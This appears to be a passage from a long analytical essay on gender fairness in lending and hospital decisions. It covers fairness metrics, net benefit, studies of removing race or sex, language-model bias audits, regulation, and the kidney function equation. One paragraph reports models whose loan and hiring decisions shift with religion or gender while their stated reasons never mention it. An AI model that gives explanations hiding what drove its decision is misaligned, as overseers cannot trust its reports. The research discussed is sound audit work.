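They also prove that no finite checklist of metrics can certify that a model is fair. If the data for the two groups differ at all, a model that passes every test on the list will fail some other test. However, their definition counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible violation, even one that is unfair to nobody. A hospital's records would fail, for example, because men have more haemoglobin on average than women. The theorem is still a good reason for an organisation to explain which comparisons matter, instead of trying to cover everything by adding more tests.

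Removing information about gender from the data does not solve the problem either. Smola and Smola prove that, when base rates differ, data cannot help predict an outcome if they contain no information about a person's group, either overall or among people with the same outcome. A lender could remove only some of this information, but the larger the difference in base rates, the more fairness it would have to give up for the same predictive value.

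These proofs treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. An organisation could then make the base rates equal by giving one group a stronger incentive, which would allow equal error rates and equal predictive value to hold together. For example, a lender might offer men a larger discount for repaying on time. But women would have good reason to call that unfair. In hospitals, incentives would do little to prevent most complications after discharge.

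### The same errors in a bank and a hospital

Suppose the outcome in the table is default and the lender refuses everyone the test flags. With equal error rates, the lender refuses 16 women and 14 men who would have repaid. These false positives mostly harm the applicants, although the lender also loses some interest. Another four women and six men get loans and default. The lender bears most of that loss, but the borrowers may end up with debts and a damaged credit record.

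Equalized odds is attractive here because it gives women and men who would repay the same 20% chance of refusal. If the lender instead made refusal equally predictive of default for both sexes, it would refuse 39% of the men who would repay. The lender would gain by preventing three more defaults, but the 13 additional creditworthy men it refused would have a strong complaint.

Now suppose the outcome is a serious complication within 30 days of discharge, and the hospital keeps everyone the test flags. Both kinds of error mainly harm the patient. A false positive keeps the patient in hospital unnecessarily, and may make someone who needs the bed wait longer. After a false negative, the patient has a complication at home, where it may be fatal. Chakradeo and colleagues add that frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to ignore real warnings, which puts other patients at risk.

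If the hospital flags men more readily, 13 more men stay unnecessarily, and three more men are already in hospital when a complication begins. A man who does not know whether he will have a complication could reasonably prefer this. The same change that gave male borrowers reason to complain may therefore help male patients, even though the numbers in the table are the same in both cases.

### When should women and men get equal decision rates?

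Demographic parity doesn't account for who repays or who becomes ill, so even a lender with perfect foresight would fail it. In the example, such a lender would refuse 20 women and 30 men. To make the rates equal, it would have to approve ten men who will default, refuse ten women who would repay, or do some of each. Similarly, to equalize its discharge rates, a hospital with perfect foresight would have to send home ten men who will have complications or keep ten women who would be fine.

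The arithmetic is the same in both settings, but the case for parity is stronger in lending. A lender can absorb the cost of some extra defaults or spread it across its customers, whereas a patient's heart attack can't be transferred to anyone else. Parity is also easier for lenders to check than equalized odds, because they seldom learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

Another argument for parity is that past discrimination may have distorted the repayment records. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) says that metrics which ignore recorded outcomes are more appropriate when those records may contain inequities that a model should not reinforce. Hospital records can have the same fault, for instance if doctors have missed a larger share of heart attacks in women than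 in men. But a hospital should respond by collecting better outcome data, because equal discharge rates would still be wrong if men really have more complications.

Parity in approval rates is most plausible for basic access to credit, such as a first credit card with a low limit, because the possible loss is small and people who are refused cannot build a repayment record. Parity is less plausible for mortgages, because a borrower who defaults may lose a home. Even for credit cards, Regulation B forbids US lenders to consider sex, so they could not achieve parity by setting separate cut-offs for women and men. They would have to look for criteria that apply to everyone and bring the approval rates closer together.

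A lender can also achieve parity by refusing more women, which helps nobody. Critics call this levelling down. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, for example, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) simulated a policy that selected a random 5% of patients for a diabetes prevention programme. This lottery satisfied demographic parity and narrowed the health gap between Asian and white patients, but it left both groups worse off because so many people who did not need the programme had to take part.

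Conditional statistical parity refines statistical parity by comparing only people who match on legitimate factors, though someone has to decide which factors are legitimate. For example, a lender might compare approval rates for women and men with similar incomes and debts. Matos and colleagues think this metric fits EU non-discrimination law well and is useful in medicine where illnesses or biological differences justify different risk estimates.

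Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, advises organisations to check whether base rates differ before they enforce parity. Adjusting the data to make base rates equal can give false reassurance. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study in which Sariola and colleagues made this adjustment to hiring data. The usual metrics then suggested parity, but data from an audit study, a more direct test for discrimination, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

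### Decision thresholds and net benefit

Instead of asking whether error rates match, a hospital can ask whether its decisions do more good than harm. The calculation starts from the decision threshold, which is the risk at which staying in hospital and going home are equally good for the patient. If the threshold is 10%, catching one complication is worth nine unnecessary stays. For N patients and a threshold t, the net benefit is

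net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / N

At a threshold of 10%, an unnecessary stay counts one-ninth as much as a complication caught. The men's net benefit in the example is then 22.4 per 100 patients if they have the same error rates as women and 24 if the hospital flags them more readily, so keeping more men is better. At a threshold of 25%, an unnecessary stay counts one-third as much and the net benefits are 19.3 and 18, so keeping fewer is better. The answer changes at a threshold of about 19%. Neither equal error rates nor equal predictive value can determine how many men to keep, because that depends on how bad an unnecessary stay is compared with a missed complication.

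The women's net benefit at the 10% threshold is only 14.2. This does not mean that the test serves women badly, since they have fewer complications to catch. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore propose a version for comparing groups:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

Here π is the share of the group that would have the outcome without treatment, and λ measures how well the treatment works, from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully effective). A group in which nobody has the outcome scores 1. If staying in hospital prevents half of the harm from complications, λ is 0.5. Using the test with equal error rates then raises women's score from 0.80 to 0.87 and men's from 0.70 to 0.81, which narrows the gap between them.

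Matos and colleagues reviewed 63 fairness metrics for clinical models and found that only subgroup net benefit measured clinical usefulness, though they think it needs more testing. They advise against equalized odds for clinical models because it combines two kinds of error and is hard to interpret. They also suggest that every group should receive a minimum acceptable level of performance, though not necessarily the same level. A hospital could not meet such a standard by making its predictions for men worse.

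A single cut-off can produce very different error rates for women and men even if a model ranks people by risk equally well within each sex. *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury* describes a model that predicts reinjury in people with unstable ankles. Overall, the model distinguished who would be reinjured about equally well in both sexes, but with one cut-off for everyone it identified 93% of the men who were reinjured and only 62% of the women. Using separate cut-offs reduced the gap in error rates by 57% without changing the model.

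The ankle researchers chose their separate cut-offs to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity, regardless of how much harm a missed injury causes. The smaller gap is therefore not evidence that women would do better.

### Do patients lose when a model omits an attribute?

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested this with UK Biobank, a large health research database. They built models with and without ethnicity to predict type 2 diabetes within five years in about 478,000 people. Doctors would refer anyone with a risk of at least 15% to a prevention programme. Including ethnicity raised Asian patients' subgroup net benefit from 9,380 to 9,435 per 10,000, and white patients' from 9,801 to 9,808. Without ethnicity, Asian patients lost more than half of their gain because the model underestimated their risk.

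The same researchers also built lung cancer screening models with and without a measure of how deprived a person's area was. Including deprivation made no meaningful difference to any group's benefit.

*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) compared US risk models for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer with and without race and ethnicity. The models without them gave inaccurate estimates for some groups, such as underestimates of Black patients' risk of heart disease and overestimates of Asian patients' risk of breast cancer. But between 95% and 98% of people would have received the same recommendation either way. For heart disease, the model without race and ethnicity had a net benefit of 388 per 10,000 people, and including them added only 2.

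The gains were small because a change in estimated risk alters the decision only for people close to the threshold. At the threshold, treatment and no treatment are equally good, so these people lose little from the wrong decision. These figures assume that the models that include race are accurate, an assumption that favours including race.

That reasoning does not transfer to loans. A lender's cut-off is where the lender, not the applicant, is indifferent between lending and refusing. A woman whose estimated risk of default is 11% when the limit is 10% may want the loan as much as any other applicant, but she gets none of it. A net benefit calculated from the lender's costs would miss most of her loss.

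It also fails in hospitals when care is scarce. Coots and colleagues simulated a shortage in which only people with a heart disease risk above 12%, rather than the usual 7.5%, could get statins. Using race and ethnicity then increased Black patients' net benefit by about 80 per 10,000. Patients just below the new cut-off were no longer close to indifferent about treatment, and they lost much more by missing out. An attribute can therefore be most useful in polar decisions, where objections to using it are also strongest.

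Scarcity can also force a choice between helping the most people and helping the worst-off. When Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues limited lung scans to 3% of people, the choice of cut-offs changed the most deprived group's subgroup net benefit by up to 4.2 per 10,000 but overall net benefit by only 0.8. On those numbers, favouring the most deprived group would reduce overall net benefit very little.

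In the UTICalc study, a fairness metric and an estimate of patients' outcomes seem to conflict. The calculator recommends taking a urine sample with a catheter if a child's risk of infection is at least 2%. The share of infections detected differed between Black children and others by 44 percentage points in the version with race, and by 14 points in the version without it. Removing race changed many recommendations, and 27 of the 112 Black children in the test data would have had a catheter that the version with race did not recommend. Yet Anderson and colleagues found no significant change in expected utility, their measure of how good the outcomes were, either overall or in the difference between the groups.

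They conclude that fairer predictions did not produce fairer outcomes, but their data do not establish this. The estimated gap in utility between the groups more than halved, and the test data may have been too small to show whether that was chance. They also based utility on medical bills, so a missed infection costs little more than another $900 emergency visit, with no allowance for the child's pain or lasting harm. The new version also added two inputs, so the study does not isolate the effect of removing race.

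### Do methods for race also work for gender?

Most of this clinical evidence concerns race, ethnicity or deprivation, and it may not apply to sex. Papers on fairness often introduce a protected attribute A, "e.g., race or gender", and then present a method that is supposed to work for either. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) argues that anyone who applies a method designed for one attribute to another should explain why it still fits. Wang accepts that some methods, such as a comparison of wages, may work for many groups.

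Wang gives the example of a language model test whose designers applied every stereotype to every group. A sentence saying that women should not work in science was therefore also rewritten to be about Asians, although the usual stereotype of Asians is closer to the opposite. Another test uses questions about approving a loan and about going on a date, and checks the answers to both for the influence of age, gender and race. A person may reasonably consider gender when choosing a date, so the test can report discrimination where nobody has reason to complain.

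Several differences affect how an auditor should measure fairness for gender:

- **Proxies.** US neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender. An address can therefore reveal a good deal about race and very little about gender, so a lender that checks only for the usual racial proxies could miss the ones that matter for women.
- **Changes over time.** A person's gender can change in ways that records do not predict. An auditor may have to ask again instead of relying on an old file.
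- **People outside the main categories.** An auditor might usefully count a multiracial person in two racial groups, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful.
- **Small groups.** New York City's rules for auditing hiring software allow auditors to leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. Wang estimates that the categories "man" and "woman" leave out 1–2% of Americans, so an audit under a similar rule could ignore non-binary people altogether. For groups too small for reliable statistics, Wang suggests adding interviews.

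The small effect of removing race in the US study therefore does not show that hospitals can safely remove sex. The heart and lung models in that study still used sex or gender after the researchers removed race. Because healthy women and men have such different troponin levels, ignoring sex might change far more than 5% of decisions about chest pain. To find out, a hospital would have to run the comparison with sex removed instead of race.

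Arguments for removing race from clinical models need scrutiny before they are applied to sex. Critics say that race is a poor stand-in for biology and that using it encourages doctors to believe in biological races. Differences between the sexes more often have a direct physical explanation. For example, the sex input in UTICalc also distinguishes circumcised from uncircumcised boys, an anatomical difference.

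Requiring a justification each time also has a drawback, since many organisations measure only what is easy. Wang acknowledges that general-purpose methods have drawn attention to groups that researchers had neglected, such as disabled people. A lender that has only a standard test for racial gaps should still try it on women and men. But before relying on the result, it should check that the test suits gender and that the gender labels are accurate, particularly if it guessed them from first names.

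## How should an AI model used in many settings handle gender?

A large language model is a system that learns from huge amounts of text and follows instructions in ordinary language. A bank might use one to assess a loan application, and a hospital might use the same model to summarise a patient's fitness for discharge. If the rules on gender differ between those tasks, a single instruction about gender will be wrong for one of them.

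If the developer tells the model always to ignore gender, that suits the bank, because lenders are not allowed to consider it. But the hospital's model needs the patient's sex to interpret a troponin result. Telling the model always to consider gender would let it interpret the blood test, but would cause the bank to break the law.

Developers of a conventional credit or discharge model can decide once whether to make it blind to gender or aware of it. A language model reads whole documents, which may reveal gender through a title, a first name, a pronoun or a mention of a husband, so it is aware of gender unless somebody removes those clues.

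### Tests that reward ignoring differences

Most fairness tests for language models assume that the right answer never depends on a person's group. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 such tests and found that 32 rewarded a model for treating every group alike. They divide tests into three kinds:

- **Descriptive tests** ask about facts, such as whether women are overrepresented in an occupation.
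- **Normative tests** ask what should happen, such as who should get a loan. The right answer depends on values that the test's designers have to choose.
- **Correlation tests** look for associations, for instance by asking a model to complete "The woman worked as". They do not specify whether the answer should match the world as it is or as it ought to be.

Wang and colleagues then built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Four are descriptive and cover religion, occupations, US discrimination law and asylum, while four are normative and cover harmful assumptions, offensive statements, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions but not in the rest. One legal question is about what a shop that bans headwear may forbid a job applicant to wear. The right answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because employers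 must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

The researchers score each model on two measures:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was called for)

Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction between groups, and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of the questions that don't. Its difference awareness is 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 75%. Guessing would score about 33% on both.

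Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude families in late 2024. GPT-4o and the smaller Gemma 2 9B scored at least 95% on popular fairness tests but rarely above 75% on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers also gave three of the larger models four instructions that others had designed to reduce bias. Difference awareness fell in almost every case. One instruction read "it is NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics", which is nearly right for a loan officer. Given instructions like this, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

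Those factual mistakes are the most convincing evidence, because a low score on a normative benchmark may only mean that the model's answers conflict with the values of the benchmark's designers. The study shows that an instruction against bias can suppress correct answers, and that a test that rewards equal treatment would not detect the problem. It does not show that such an instruction makes a model misread a blood test, because none of the benchmarks covers medicine and the scores combine gender with race and religion.

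### Changing an applicant's gender

An auditor can test a language model used for lending like any other credit model, by switching the applicant's gender. The result is easy to interpret. Lenders are not allowed to use gender at all, so a consistent difference in the model's decisions is an error whichever sex it favours.

In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to rate a $10,000 loan application on a scale from 0 to 100. The applicant always earned $50,000 and had a credit score of 680, while gender, race, age, citizenship and education varied. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, which produced 5,760 ratings.

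The models rated women 0.53 points higher than men on average (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.81), and 16 of the 18 favoured women. A university degree added 1.54 points. The average rating was 77, so half a point would change few decisions unless many applicants were close to the lender's cut-off. But the lender would still be treating women and men differently, and it could not attribute the difference to repayment records.

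Chupilkin's instructions stated each applicant's gender and race, and stating them might itself affect the ratings. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, signalled them only through names. They put 40 names on each of 12 loan applications and did the same for job applications and emergency cases. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, approved or refused them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or gender was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

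The two audits do not necessarily conflict, since a name is a weaker signal than a stated gender and a five-point scale can hide small differences. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that being listed first of four candidates improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to the largest they measured for race or gender. A bank should therefore shuffle applicants before asking a model to rank them.

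A model's explanations are a poor substitute for these tests. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that changed models' decisions but that the models seldom gave as reasons. In one loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision after the researchers changed a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the same debts as a decisive problem in one answer and as acceptable in the other, without citing religion in either. In hiring, five of the seven models they tested favoured women by roughly three to five percentage points but rarely gave gender as a reason.

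### Changing a patient's gender

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an audit by Omar and colleagues (2025). They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's social background, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for patients labelled LGBTQIA+ as for other groups. That label combines gender identity with sexual orientation, so the result provides little evidence about how the models treat women compared with men.

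In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) took 9,346 files from a Boston hospital's emergency department and made a second version of each with the opposite gender and a new first name. Five models then assigned each version an urgency level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The table shows how often each model gave the two versions different levels. The last column is the number of pairs in which the woman was rated less urgent divided by the number in which the man was.

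| Model | Original files | Name, age and gender removed | Told to ignore demographics | Ratio, original files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 1.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 11.3% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 34.3% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 48.9% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because each changed its answer in more than 5% of pairs. The second column of figures gives reason to doubt this for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, which changed their answers about as often as before, or more often, once the name, age and gender were removed. The two versions of a file should then be identical, so these changes must come from the models' inconsistency.

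The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random changes should affect women and men equally. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%. For chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent 91 times and the man 10 times. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83. GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral did not clearly favour either sex, and Nemotron rated men less urgent slightly more often.

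Audits of pain treatment have found less evidence of bias. In one study of emergency patients with similar pain, human doctors gave opioids to 45% of women and 56% of men. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, looked for a similar gap in 17 models, using six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. None of the 1,386 comparisons by race and sex remained statistically significant after correction, and differences in rated pain were less than one point out of ten. The results for opioids are less certain because a smaller study of four models in the same paper could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

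*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, did find that one, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication. The audits used different cases and questions, so a hospital cannot assume that either result applies to its own model.

### When is a changed answer wrong?

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) audited emergency triage on the assumption that urgency should never depend on sex. They acknowledge that sex may sometimes justify a different decision, but the US triage guidelines contain no explicit sex-based rules. The assumption is reasonable for many complaints but would fail for results such as troponin levels, which mean different things in women and men.

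| File in which only the gender changes | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|
| Loan application | No |
| Pain from a broken thigh bone | No |
| Troponin of 20 ng/L on Abbott's test | Yes, because it is above the threshold for women only |
| Haemoglobin of 12.5 grams per decilitre | Yes, because it usually indicates anaemia in men only |
| Whether someone at home can care for the patient | No, the hospital should ask |
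| Chest pain before any test results | Unsettled |

An audit that counts every change as bias would give a perfect score to a model that misread all the troponin and haemoglobin results.

Chest pain is the hardest case and the one where DeepSeek's and Gemini's urgency ratings differed most between women and men. A lower rating for women could reflect the lower rate of heart attacks and deaths among US women with chest pain, or it could copy doctors' habit of investigating women less.

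Young and Matthews compared the models' urgency levels with hospital admissions. Within each of DeepSeek's levels, admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. This does not show whether the lower ratings for women are justified, because doctors decide whom to admit, and a net shift affecting about 4% of women would barely change these rates. Until a hospital has better evidence, it should treat the lower ratings as a fault, since a woman having a heart attack may die if she waits too long.

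### Removing gender from the file

For loans, the safest remedy is to remove gender before the model receives the application, so the bank doesn't have to trust the model to follow an instruction. In the triage audit, removing names, ages and genders reduced the share of answers Gemini changed to 0.5%, about the same as the 0.4% it changed when the researchers gave it identical files twice. The bank's software must remove titles, first names and pronouns as well as any stated gender. Proxies for gender may remain, as they do in conventional credit models.

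This remedy would be dangerous for many discharge decisions. The triage audit is weak evidence that it is safe. Gemini's agreement with the hospital's original urgency levels hardly fell, from 0.598 to 0.584 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the files contained symptoms, vital signs, medical history and medicines, with no blood test results for the model to misread. The score also rises when the model agrees with staff who may have underestimated women's urgency.

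### Instructions for each task

General instructions to be fair have had mixed results. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2025) found that language models recommended denying mortgages to Black applicants more often than to otherwise identical white applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals. This is encouraging for lenders, but the experiment did not vary applicants' gender.

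In the triage audit, telling models to consider only clinical severity and ignore demographics lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged at 2.12. With the same instruction, GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral changed their answers in more than a third of pairs. The researchers think the instruction may have drawn attention to gender, but it may only have made the models less consistent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced all five models' agreement with the original urgency levels, though the researchers tried only one such prompt and none of the models was designed mainly for reasoning.

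A more specific instruction could tell the bank's model to assess only a list of financial facts. The hospital's model could receive the patient's recorded sex, a table of the tests that have separate thresholds, and an instruction not to assume that a wife will provide care at home. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for factual questions, in which the system looks up relevant documents before answering. When their instructions encouraged models to notice differences between groups, the models recognised more real differences but also made more distinctions where none was called for. This result supports writing separate instructions for each task, but Wang and colleagues did not test them.

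### Separate tests for each setting

A bank cannot rely on a hospital's audit of the same model, or on an audit of the same task with different settings. In their pain study, Young and Matthews found that the same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and how it was set up. Gender made far less difference. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that approval in one format, such as rating applicants individually, does not carry over to another, such as ranking them.

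Each organisation should therefore test the exact system it plans to use. It needs to submit some files twice without changes, to separate the effect of gender from ordinary inconsistency. It should also vary how the file reveals gender. In DeepSeek's triage files, the ratio was 1.57 when only the word for gender changed, compared with 2.15 when the name changed too.

Tests that include only men and women can also mislead. Huang, Shamim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested six models on insurance claims and found that comparing male and female claimants under a single prompt led to wrong conclusions about bias. A bank can easily add non-binary applicants to its tests, because changing an applicant's gender should not change the model's answer. A hospital has a harder task, because the correct reading of a blood test may depend on a patient's anatomy or hormone treatment,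 which a gender label does not specify.

The most useful test for a hospital would combine files in which the answer should change with the patient's gender and files in which it should not, much like the two halves of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks. Doctors would have to write the correct answers in advance. They could do this for troponin and haemoglobin, but for early chest pain they would first need better evidence about which women and men are in danger.

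A user of a public chatbot may paste in a loan refusal and a blood test during the same conversation. No bank or hospital has removed gender from the file or written instructions for the task, so the model itself has to identify which question depends on the user's sex. Its developer therefore needs to test both kinds of question together.

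## Who should decide which attributes are protected?

No single body is well placed to make the whole decision. Elected legislatures should decide whether lenders may use sex, because that is mainly a dispute between people whose interests conflict. Medical professionals are better able to judge whether a test result means something different in women and men, but they must publish their reasons. Lenders and hospitals should look for groups the law has overlooked, which requires asking the people affected.

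### Legislatures and courts

When one group's gain is another's loss, legislatures have the best claim to decide which attributes are protected. Voters can remove legislators, and the laws they pass bind every lender and hospital. Legislatures can also accept less accurate decisions in order to protect people, which a lender competing for customers is unlikely to do alone. They usually fail by leaving gaps, because they tend to legislate for one attribute or one kind of decision at a time.

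Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, describe such gaps in European law. Most of the team work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, so they write as people who have to build models that comply. They compared four EU directives from 2000 to 2006:

| Attribute | Employment | Loans and other services | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnic origin | Covered | Covered | Covered |
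| Sex | Covered | Covered | Covered, as a service |
| Religion, disability, age, sexual orientation | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

These directives forbid banks from refusing a woman a loan because of her sex, but not because of her religion or disability. National laws can protect other attributes, as Finland's did for age and language in the Svea Ekonomi case.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a much longer list of protected attributes, but it binds EU institutions and national governments, not private companies directly. In 2021 the European Commission proposed applying the whole list to consumer credit. The list includes "property", which a mortgage lender needs to consider, so a list of general principles needs some adjustment before it can govern a credit model. The directive the EU adopted in 2023 lets lenders offer different terms where objective criteria justify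 them.

Regoli and colleagues conclude that developers in many fields have no clear list of protected attributes to follow. They name the UK's Equality Act 2010 as an exception because it puts nine protected characteristics into one law. Even with a complete list, a bank could hardly check its model for bias against a religious group, because many applicants would rather not state their religion.

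Regoli and colleagues also suggest that, for especially sensitive decisions, the law could list the only variables a model may use instead of listing protected attributes. The law would then accept any resulting differences between groups. A lender could probably work from a short list of financial facts, but a discharge model may need hundreds of diagnoses and test results, a list that a legislature could not easily keep up to date.

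Courts can protect people who would be outvoted, and judges have to explain their decisions. But courts can rule only on the claims people bring, and Eric Loomis did not bring an equal protection claim against the use of gender in COMPAS.

### Regulators

Regulators have specialist staff and can obtain data that companies keep from everyone else. In the Apple Card case, New York's regulator could analyse all the applicants' records, while the people complaining could compare only their own credit limits. Regulators can also change a rule without waiting for a new statute.

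Regulators' flexibility makes their decisions less stable. The CFPB removed disparate impact from US credit rules in 2026 although Congress had not changed the law, and HHS has issued three versions of its hospital rules since 2016, each under a different administration. A company that expects the next government to reverse a rule has less reason to invest in complying with it. Legislatures could reduce this problem by deciding the main questions, such as whether a neutral rule can count as discrimination, and leaving regulators to work out how to measure discrimination.

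### Developers, lenders and hospitals

The organisation that builds or uses a model knows its data best and can often correct a fault quickly. But it may have a stake in which attributes are protected, as a lender does when an unfair model is profitable. It may also check only the groups that the law already names.

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 67% compared patients by sex, 64% by race or ethnicity and 36% by age. Only 19% used socioeconomic factors such as income or insurance, 14% used clinical factors such as other illnesses, and 5% used features of the hospital or its equipment. No study looked at disability, although many laws protect it, or at patients with limited English. The review covered one database and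 only papers that mentioned "bias mitigation", so other research may be more varied.

The same researchers then asked who might lose out from three AI tools at Stanford Health Care. They interviewed 20 patients, clinicians and developers individually and held two focus groups of four patients each. People named 11 groups, including these:

| Tool | Purpose | Groups possibly at risk |
|---|---|---|
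| LabAlert | Tells doctors when a repeat blood test is probably unnecessary | Patients on dialysis, chemotherapy or drugs that prevent clots |
| HeartRead | Looks for signs of a rare heart muscle disease in ECGs | Young Black athletes, whose healthy ECGs can resemble the disease |
| SendOff | Predicts which patients will return within 30 days of discharge | Patients who have limited English, are poor or homeless, or have a mental illness or diabetes |

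Staff use SendOff to choose patients for a programme that helps older people move from hospital to home. One patient pointed out that people who struggle with English may not understand which medicines to collect. They may return to hospital because they misunderstood their instructions, not because their illness got worse. An interpreter might then help them more than extra medical care. A model trained on hospital records would not reveal which reason applied.

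Mahamadou and colleagues did not test most of these suggestions about who might be at risk. The best-supported concern came from a developer, who said earlier versions of SendOff had performed worse for several groups, including patients with diabetes. The final list does not include women or men, but that is weak evidence that sex does not matter, because people can easily miss a problem they have never seen. A hospital needs the interviews as well as the usual comparison by sex.

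### Professional bodies and the kidney equation

Professional bodies have technical knowledge and influence over what their members do. They can go wrong by judging their own members' work, or by treating a choice between patients' interests as purely technical. The US revision of the kidney function equation involved both risks, although the process was unusually thorough.

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly requires an infusion, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a muscle waste product that is also used in the liver score. For almost two decades, the standard US equations adjusted the estimate for age, sex and whether the patient was Black. Researchers thought all three affected creatinine through muscle mass or diet, according to the laboratory medicine association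 ADLM.

*Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* reports that, at the same creatinine level, the race adjustment raised a Black patient's estimated kidney function by 16% in one equation and 21% in another. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, staff in the study that produced the older equation assigned participants' ethnicity without explicit criteria, probably by skin colour.

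A higher estimate makes the kidneys look healthier. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that too high an estimate could delay a Black patient's placement on the transplant list, because US patients can start building up waiting time only when their GFR falls to about 20.

Some hospitals decided on their own to change how they used race in estimating kidney function. The laboratory at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital began reporting two estimates, with and without the race adjustment, and labelled them "high muscle mass" and "low muscle mass" (Titus, 2021). Neil Powe, the hospital's chief of medicine, said that a small group had lobbied for the change without others' knowledge and that it "stereotyped ethnic groups even more". Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had more success when it dropped the adjustment in 2017. Before then, 26% of its Black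 transplant patients and 70% of its white ones had joined the transplant waiting list before starting dialysis. The percentage for Black patients rose steadily after the change.

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force, which Powe led with the kidney specialist Cynthia Delgado. It heard from 97 experts and took evidence from 450 other people, including patients, relatives, students and clinicians. *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2022) explains that the task force found 26 ways to estimate GFR and studied five in detail, comparing their accuracy, their practicality for laboratories, the diversity of the people in the data, and the likely consequences for patients. Healio's *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; ‘more work ahead’* (2021) reports that the members did not vote on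 every issue because they disagreed about some, but Powe said they all supported the final solution.

In September 2021 the task force recommended a new equation without race. It had set out to reconsider race, not sex, and the new equation still uses sex. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the formula:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

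Scr is the creatinine level in mg/dL, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.2 gets an estimate of 74, while a woman with the same age and creatinine level gets 55. Doctors generally treat a lasting value below 60 as chronic kidney disease, so she may get a diagnosis that he does not. Her estimate is 25% lower than his, a bigger difference than the 16% race adjustment in the equation that the new one replaced.

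The usual reason for treating the two attributes differently is that sex is biological, while race is a social category. The US kidney institute's page, NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, adds that race does not reliably account for genetic diversity. This is a good reason to distrust racial labels, but it does not make removing them free of cost. Titus reports how three versions of the equation performed in 4,050 people whose GFR researchers had measured directly:

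| Equation | Black patients: correct disease stage | Black patients: median error | Other patients: correct disease stage | Other patients: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, with race | 63% | 3.7 too high | 69% | 0.5 too high |
| Old, with the race adjustment deleted | 59% | 7.1 too low | 69% | 0.5 too high |
| New, refitted without race | 62% | 3.6 too low | 67% | 3.9 too high |

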